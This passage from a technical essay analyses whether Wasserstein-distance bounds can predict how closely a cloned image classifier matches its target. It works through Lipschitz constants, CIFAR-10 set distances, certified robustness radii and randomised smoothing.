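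A confident classifier can't have an arbitrarily small L. Suppose the target puts nearly all its probability on "cat" for one image and on "dog" for another at distance $s$. Its outputs are then almost 2 apart, so L is at least about $2/s$, and the condition $LW_1<2$ requires $W_1<s$. In other words, the best plan for turning real images into generated ones must move them less, on average, than the distance between the two closest images that the target confidently puts in different classes. (If the clone is much smoother than the target, separate constants for the two models can raise this limit, but at most to $2s$.)

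In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels are about 2.75 apart, so for a target that has confidently memorised its training set, the bound with a shared L is vacuous once $W_1$ reaches about 2.75. Adversarial examples lower this threshold much further, because they are confidently misclassified images very close to correctly classified ones.

### How far apart are sets of CIFAR images?

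Researchers who study image generators have computed $W_1$ exactly for finite sets of images. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) reports a distance of 41.21 between two sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using a linear program to find the optimal plan. *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin, 2019) reports 24.78 between subsets of the same dataset.

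Both figures are too large for pixel values from 0 to 1. CIFAR values on that scale have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two randomly chosen images are on average at most about $0.25\sqrt{2\times3072}\approx19.6$ apart, and the average distance under the optimal plan is no larger than under random pairing. If the first figure refers to standardised pixels and the second to pixels from −1 to 1, they correspond to about 10.3 and 12.4 on the 0-to-1 scale. A distance of about 10 is therefore plausible for sets of this size, although the preprocessing is a guess.

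These are distances between two sets of real photographs. If both sets are random samples from the same distribution, the true $W_1$ is zero, and the measured distance comes entirely from the finite sample size. Few photographs have a close match in the other set, so even the optimal transport plan moves most of them a long way.

This sampling effect shrinks very slowly as the number of samples grows. Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of samples from a 20-dimensional Gaussian, about the dimension some estimates give for CIFAR-10. Extrapolating from samples of up to 10,000 points, they estimated that reducing the distance between the two samples to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ points. In $d$ dimensions, the error falls roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ with $n$ samples, so halving it takes about $2^d$ times as many. *MSW* (2026), which proposes a different distance for comparing sets of images, also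 notes that the number of images needed to estimate $W_1$ grows exponentially with the number of pixel values.

On average, the distance between two samples is at least as large as the distance between the distributions they come from. Using the sample distance in the theorem therefore gives a bound that holds on average but can be far too loose. Suppose the $\ell_1$ loss between two models is always between 0 and 2, and we measure it on two sets of 10,000 photographs drawn independently from the same distribution and not used to train either model. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far averages of independent bounded quantities differ from their expectations, the average losses on the two sets differ by less than 0.04 with 95% probability. With a sample distance of 10 and L = 1, the Wasserstein bound allows them to differ by 20.

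Lower bounds on $W_1$ are easier to get, because any 1-Lipschitz function provides one. For example, the sum of an image's pixel values divided by √3072 shows that if generated CIFAR-sized images are on average $b$ brighter than real ones, $W_1$ is at least $55.4b$. A difference of 13 grey levels in average brightness puts $W_1$ above 2.75, and 23 levels put it at about 5 or more. For a finite set of queries, $W_1$ is also at least the average distance from a real image to its nearest query, because any transport plan moves each real image at least as far as its nearest query.

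Training a network to estimate $W_1$ is riskier. A Wasserstein GAN trains a "critic" to score real images higher than generated ones while keeping its slope at about 1, and the difference in average scores is the estimate of $W_1$. Stanczuk and colleagues trained critics on their two fixed sets of photographs for 300,000 steps. After they divided the score differences by the largest slope they could find, the estimates were about a tenth of the true value of 41.21, which would make the theorem's bound about ten times too small. An explicit pairing of the images is safer because its average distance is never below $W_1$ for those two sets.

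A smaller $W_1$ doesn't necessarily mean better queries either. Stanczuk and colleagues found that a batch of copies of the average face was closer to a batch of real face photographs than a second batch of photographs was. An attacker who submitted the same blurred face repeatedly would get a smaller distance than one who submitted photographs, but would learn the target's answer for only one image.

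### The Wasserstein bound with measured constants

The theorem uses a Lipschitz constant for the probabilities, but most measurements are for logits. If the logits have constant $L_2$ in $\ell_2$, the softmax probabilities have a constant of at most $L_2/\sqrt2$ in $\ell_1$. For a 1-Lipschitz network that doesn't rescale its logits, this bound is about 0.71.

A label flip gives a lower bound on an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant. In Brau and colleagues' example, the margin of a ResNet-56 around one image falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The top class's probability falls from above 0.999 to at most 0.5, and the other classes gain what it loses. The probability vector therefore moves by almost 1 in $\ell_1$, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 14.

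The table gives the bound for ρ = 1, assuming that the target and clone have the same Lipschitz constant. At this ρ, a bound of 4 or more rules nothing out. The last two rows use the largest slopes that Khromov and Singh found at training images, assuming they measured slope per unit of pixel value on the 0-to-1 scale. If they used standardised pixels instead, the bounds are about four times as large.

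| Network | Constant for probabilities | Bound if $W_1=5$ | Bound if $W_1=10$ | Informative only if $W_1$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz logits | at most 0.71 | 7.1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| ResNet-56 | at least 14 | at least 140 | at least 280 | 0.14 |
| Convolutional network, width 40 | 75, if the logits' constant is 106 | 750 | 1,500 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional network, width 10 | 535, if the logits' constant is 756 | 5,300 | 10,700 | 0.0037 |

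The bound is vacuous at a distance of 5 even for a pair of 1-Lipschitz networks. For the ResNet-56, it is informative only if $W_1$ is below 0.14, which is less than the distance produced by changing every pixel value by one grey level.

The last two rows are less certain. The measured slope is only a lower bound on the logits' true constant, so the true constant may be larger. But the conversion from logits to probabilities may greatly overstate how steep the probabilities are. Khromov and Singh found that softmax sharply lowered the largest slope in a network trained on short one-dimensional signals. For the network of width 40, softmax would have to lower the constant from 75 to below 0.4 to make the bound informative at a distance of 5.

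An upper bound on L computed from the weights is even less useful here. The product bound for a ResNet-50 is about 10²⁷ before training starts, so $W_1$ would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ for the resulting bound to be informative.

### The margin certificate on an ordinary network

Any positive certified radius guarantees that the classifier's prediction stays the same within it, so the bound is never empty in the same sense. But the radius can be too small to cover any change to a stored image. The smallest such change is one grey level in one pixel value, a distance of 1/255 ≈ 0.0039.

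In Khromov and Singh's two-input network, the radius depends on which constant is used. For a point with a margin of 4, the product bound of 389.1 gives a guaranteed radius of 4/(√2 × 389.1) = 0.0073. The steepest slope at a training point, 135.8, gives 0.0208, but this radius isn't guaranteed. A dense search of the whole domain found a slope of 144.2, so the correct global certificate can be at most 0.0196. The radius from the training points is at least 6% too large for a global certificate, even in a problem small enough to search almost completely.

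For a classifier of ImageNet size, the two numbers are much further apart. Suppose an image has a margin of 10 and the steepest sampled slope is 1,000 in pixel units, close to the value measured earlier for the ResNet-18. The formula then gives a radius of 0.0071, enough for a change of one grey level in three of the image's 150,528 values. If the product bound is 40 orders of magnitude above that slope, as it is for ResNet-50, the guaranteed radius is about 7 × 10⁻⁴³. Every other stored image is further away than that, so the guarantee covers only the original.

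A constant sampled around one image gives a more relevant radius, but guaranteeing that radius requires an upper bound on the slope over the whole ball around the image. In the earlier attack example, the margin was 6 and its slope reached at least 16 within 0.5 of the image, which gives a radius of 6/16 = 0.375. If a longer search found a slope of 24, the radius would drop to 0.25.

Khromov and Singh found that the slope of residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 is much larger at a few training images than at the rest. A bound based on a global Lipschitz constant applies the steepest slope to every image, so it probably understates the robustness of most of them.

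### Why no better proof can tighten the Wasserstein bound

The large numbers in the table might suggest that the theorem's proof is wasteful. For some pairs of models, however, the gap equals the bound exactly. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality explains why:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\max_{\varphi\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\big(\mathbb E_{x\sim P}[\varphi(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}[\varphi(x)]\big).$$

Stanczuk and colleagues point out that allowing all K-Lipschitz functions multiplies this maximum by K. The theorem uses only the fact that the loss has Lipschitz constant $2\rho L$ as a function of the image, and $2\rho LW_1$ is the largest gap that any function with this constant can have.

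Such a function can be the loss between two L-Lipschitz models. Let φ be a function that reaches the maximum, with a constant added so that it is never negative on the images. Let the target's score be $L\varphi$ and the clone's be $-L\varphi$, and let the loss be ρ times the absolute difference. The loss at an image is then $2\rho L\varphi$, and the gap is exactly $2\rho LW_1$.

In the earlier example of black, grey and white one-pixel images, the best φ is $|x-0.5|$, which averages 1/2 on real images and 1/3 on generated ones. These averages differ by 1/6, which is the $W_1$ found earlier. With ρ = L = 1, the two models' average losses are 1 and 2/3, and the gap of 1/3 equals the bound. The same construction works for two-class probabilities if L times the largest distance between images is at most 1.

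A proof that uses only ρ, L and $W_1$ therefore cannot give a smaller bound for all models. A smaller bound needs more information about the two models, such as whether their scores rise and fall together. In the worst case, the clone's score falls wherever the target's rises, which would not happen with a well-trained clone. The earlier bound accounts for this because it uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the models.

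### Average slopes between paired images

Another way to use more information is to replace the steepest slope anywhere with the average slope along the lines that the proof uses. For a real image $x$ paired with a generated image $y$, let

$$S_f(x,y)=\int_0^1\big\|J_f\big(y+t(x-y)\big)\big\|\,dt$$

be the average Jacobian norm of a model $f$ along the line between them. With any pairing $\pi$ of real and generated images,

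$$|R_P-R_Q|\;\le\;\rho\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\big[(S_{f_t}(x,y)+S_{f_s}(x,y))\,\|x-y\|\big].$$

The global Lipschitz constant can be much larger than the average slope between two inputs. If a model has a slope of 100 over a distance of 0.01 and is flat for the rest of a line of length 5, its average slope along the line is 0.2. Its output changes by at most 1 between the two ends, while a global constant of 100 would allow a change of 500.

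Slopes measured at real images can't replace this average, because most of each line may lie far from any real image. Suppose both models are flat around every real and generated image, but the clone's prediction changes abruptly halfway between the two groups and the target's doesn't. Every slope measured at an image is then zero, yet the clone can match the target exactly on the generated images and disagree with it on all the real ones.

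Existing measurements cover little of this region. Khromov and Singh added random noise to their one-dimensional signals and found little change in the largest slope. On CIFAR-10, their attacks moved images by at most 0.5, whereas paired photographs are around 10 apart. Some targets, such as the ensemble defence by Kariyappa and colleagues, are also designed to be steeper away from real images.

A simpler version needs no Jacobians, only the changes in the outputs:

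$$|R_P-R_Q|\;\le\;\rho\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\big[\|f_t(x)-f_t(y)\|_1+\|f_s(x)-f_s(y)\|_1\big].$$

When the models output probabilities, the bound never exceeds 4ρ, but it may be close to that if the pairing ignores the classes. With ten equally common classes and confident predictions, an unrelated pair gets different labels 90% of the time, so each model's average change is about 1.8 and the bound is about 3.6ρ. For the $\ell_1$ loss, where the gap can't exceed 2, the bound only helps if the two models' average changes add up to less than 2.

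Evaluating this bound requires both models' outputs on real images, and anyone who has those could calculate the clone's loss on those images directly. Neither an attacker, who lacks the real images, nor a defender, who lacks the clone, can evaluate the bound. The average slope is therefore more useful for explaining why a clone did well than for predicting whether it will.

### A constant that holds for most pairs

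An analyst can also allow exceptions. Suppose that for a randomly drawn pair $(x,y)$, both models' outputs change by at most $L\|x-y\|$, except with probability β. On the exceptional pairs, probabilities still change by at most 2, so if the pairing is optimal,

$$|R_P-R_Q|\;\le\;2\rho\,(LW_1+2\beta).$$

With $W_1=5$, L = 0.1 and exceptions in 10% of pairs, the bound is 1.4ρ. A global constant of 14 for the same models would give 140ρ.

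Testing pairs of images gives an estimate of the exception rate β. If 1,000 independently drawn pairs contain no exception, β is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so exceptions add at most about 0.012ρ to the bound. Testing requires both models' outputs on real and generated images, so it has the same practical problem as measuring the average slope. The estimate also applies only to the kind of pairs tested, and β may change if the attacker retrains the generator or users start submitting different kinds of photographs.

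Exceptions are acceptable in a statement about average loss, but they undermine a robustness certificate because an attacker looks for the rare directions in which the output changes fastest. Random pairs of inputs almost never differ in those directions.

### Capping the distance

The total variation bound, mentioned earlier, requires no Lipschitz condition at all, but it gives no credit for near-copies of real images. For probabilities, a bound that combines it with the Wasserstein bound does:

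$$|R_P-R_Q|\;\le\;2\rho\,\inf_\pi\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\big[\min(L\|x-y\|,\,2)\big].$$

The bound holds because each model's output changes by at most $L\|x-y\|$ and never by more than 2. If L is small enough, the cap of 2 never applies and the bound reduces to the Wasserstein bound. As L grows, the cap comes to apply to every pair of different images, and the bound approaches 4ρ times the total variation distance.

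Suppose a generator produces near-copies of real images, 0.01 away, 90% of the time and useless images 50 away the rest of the time. The average distance is about 5. With L = 14, the ordinary bound from this pairing is about 140ρ, but the capped bound is

$$2\rho\,(0.9\times0.14+0.1\times2)\approx0.65\rho .$$

If no near-copy is exact, the total variation bound is 4ρ. The capped bound still needs a valid L and helps only if many generated images are very close to real ones. For L = 14, the capped bound treats the output as changing completely for every pair more than 0.14 apart.

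Measuring distance between features instead of pixels might make the images closer. *MSW* describes the usual way to evaluate generators, which is to map each image to a vector with a pretrained network and compare the two sets of vectors. The theorem would apply with such a distance only if both the target and the clone were Lipschitz functions of that vector. They may not be, because the pretrained network can map two images to the same vector even when the target's outputs for them differ.

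*MSW* itself compares the two sets in pixel space along many one-dimensional projections, where computing the Wasserstein distance only requires sorting. But projecting the sets without stretching distances can't increase the Wasserstein distance between them, so the result is a lower bound on $W_1$ and can't replace it in the theorem.

### Adding noise

Randomised smoothing, introduced in the previous section, also limits the slope of the averaged scores themselves. Let $p(x)$ be a score between 0 and 1, and let $\hat p(x)=\mathbb E[p(x+\sigma z)]$ be its average when each pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Moving the derivative from $p$ to the Gaussian density gives the slope of $\hat p$ in any direction $u$ of length 1:

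$$u^{\top}\nabla\hat p(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[p(x+\sigma z)\,(u^{\top}z)\big].$$

Since $p$ is at most 1 and $u^\top z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, the slope is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb E|u^{\top}z|=\frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma},$$

which is the constant given by Salman and colleagues (2019). At σ = 0.25 it is 3.19. For a single score, it is twice as large as necessary. Subtracting 1/2 from $p$ doesn't change the slope, because $u^\top z$ averages zero, and it reduces the largest possible absolute value from 1 to 1/2. For a whole vector of probabilities measured in $\ell_1$, on the other hand, $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ is exactly right. A classifier with two classes and a flat boundary reaches it.

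With σ = 0.25, the condition $LW_1<2$ requires $W_1$ to be below 0.63. For the bound to be informative at a distance of 5, σ would have to be above 2, which is about eight times the standard deviation of the pixel values, and few classifiers could recognise anything under that much noise.

The clone needs a constant too, and the attacker has no reason to smooth it. Adding noise to the test images, instead of changing either model, gets around this. If the loss is between 0 and $M$, its averages on noisy real images and noisy generated images differ by at most

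$$\frac{M}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,W_1(P,Q),$$

with no assumption about the target or the clone. For the $\ell_1$ loss, where $M=2$, this is again $3.19\,W_1$ at σ = 0.25. However, the result describes how well the clone copies the target on noisy images, and the two models may behave differently on clean ones.

Noise is more useful for robustness, because the distances involved are much smaller. If the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes are 0.9 and 0.1, the constant of 3.19 gives a certified radius of 0.8/3.19 = 0.25. The version of the bound that uses the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function raises the radius to 0.32. Either radius covers a change of one grey level in every value of a CIFAR image, which is a distance of 0.217.
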